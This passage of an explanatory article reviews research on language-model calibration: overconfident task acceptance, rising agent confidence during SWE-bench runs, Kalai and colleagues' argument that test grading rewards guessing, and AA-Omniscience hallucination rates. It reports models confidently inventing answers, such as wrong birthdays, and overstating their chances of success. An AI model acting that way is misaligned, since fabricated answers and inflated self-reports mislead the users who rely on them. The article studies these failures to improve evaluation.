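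Every model remained overconfident after this experience, with an average estimate above 50%, but some became much more selective. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time, as often as a perfect predictor would, and its profits rose. It had started to decline the offers it was least sure of. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it hadn't become better at telling which tasks it would succeed at. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how often it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero.

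Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions made sense given the estimates. With equal gains and losses, someone indifferent to risk should accept any offer with a chance of success above 50%. For each model and each level of profit so far, the researchers found the confidence cutoff that best separated accepted offers from declined offers. Nearly all decisions fell on the expected side of the cutoff. The cutoffs showed that every model was averse to risk.

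The models therefore made roughly rational choices from inflated estimates. Suppose a model earns a dollar for each task it solves, loses a dollar for each it fails, and accepts a task when it estimates its chance of success at above 65%. If it estimates 80% for a group of tasks but can solve only half of them, it accepts them all, expecting to earn 60 cents on each, and earns nothing on average. Lowering its estimates would improve its choices even if it kept making decisions the same way.

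The evidence for rationality is weaker than it looks, because the model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same reply, with the estimate first. It may have chosen a decision to fit the number it had just written. *Nudgeability* found similarly that adding an unfounded statement of confidence changed whether models asked for help. The choice of tasks may also have made discrimination easier. For most of the models, the solvable tasks were those every model had solved and the unsolvable tasks were those every model had failed, so a model could have told them apart by judging general difficulty alone.

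The last experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in software projects. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could each take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, on each task. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the bug, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

Most models' estimates did not improve as the models became familiar with each task, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first action for only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. Models that reasoned before each action did no better than the others, and some did worse.

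For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose during the first steps and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also crept up on tasks they went on to fail, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. Kaddour and colleagues saw something similar when a model's confidence in its dark-mode setting rose after it read its own faulty code. A user who sees an agent's estimate climb from 60% to 90% shouldn't treat the rise itself as a sign that the work is going well. An independent check, such as running the program's tests, would be better evidence.

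### Why models answer when they are unsure

Models often answer even when their own letter would be F. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute this largely to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing never lowers the score and sometimes raises it, so training a model to do well on these tests teaches it to guess. For example, a model that picks a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that says "I don't know" has none.

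Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. They also looked at ten widely used tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. They think special tests for invented answers can't do much to change this as long as the main tests reward guessing.

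They propose that tests state the penalty for an error in the question itself. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level $t$. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

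which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. This is the rule for withholding answers in reverse, since it starts from the desired confidence and works out the cost of an error. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and at 90% it is 9. (The paper gives 2 points for a threshold of 75%, but its formula makes it 3.)

Test designers have used penalties for wrong answers before, usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues argue that an unstated penalty forces every model to compromise, because the best amount of guessing depends on the size of the penalty. With a stated penalty, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. A tester could check whether it does so from its right and wrong answers at each threshold, without asking how confident it is.

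Telling a model the penalty is not enough to make it adjust its answers to it, as Moon's experiment with stated thresholds showed. The proposal is mainly about what developers reward.

An F and a confident answer can appear together for the same reason. Ordinary grading rewards only the answer, so a model can learn to always attempt one without learning when to write F.

### How often current models guess

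Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess instead of declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The October 2026 version has 3,000, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer:

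$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 51% at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for the model before it. Artificial Analysis has since changed its questions, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the current ones.

On the results page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, with 4% each. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67. So it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%.

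A model can have a high rate even if most of its answers are right. Out of every 1,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 got about 790 right and 120 wrong, and left about 90 unanswered or only partly answered. If it learned the answers to 40 of those 90, its rate would rise from 57% to 71%, because the same 120 errors would be counted against 170 failures instead of 210. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B.

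Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models now gives some credit for declining to answer. The firm says that accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate for another 5%. This is a step towards the grading that Kalai and colleagues recommend, although the questions don't state the penalty.

These figures measure behaviour, not self-reports, because the test never asks a model how confident it is. A model that guesses on most of the questions it can't answer might still write F before each of those guesses if a user asked it for a T or F first. Another model might decline often because its training made it cautious, yet be poor at predicting which of its answers will be right. But when a model with a rate near 60% answers without expressing doubt, the absence of an "I don't know" is little reassurance, so asking separately for a T or F could still give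 the user useful information.
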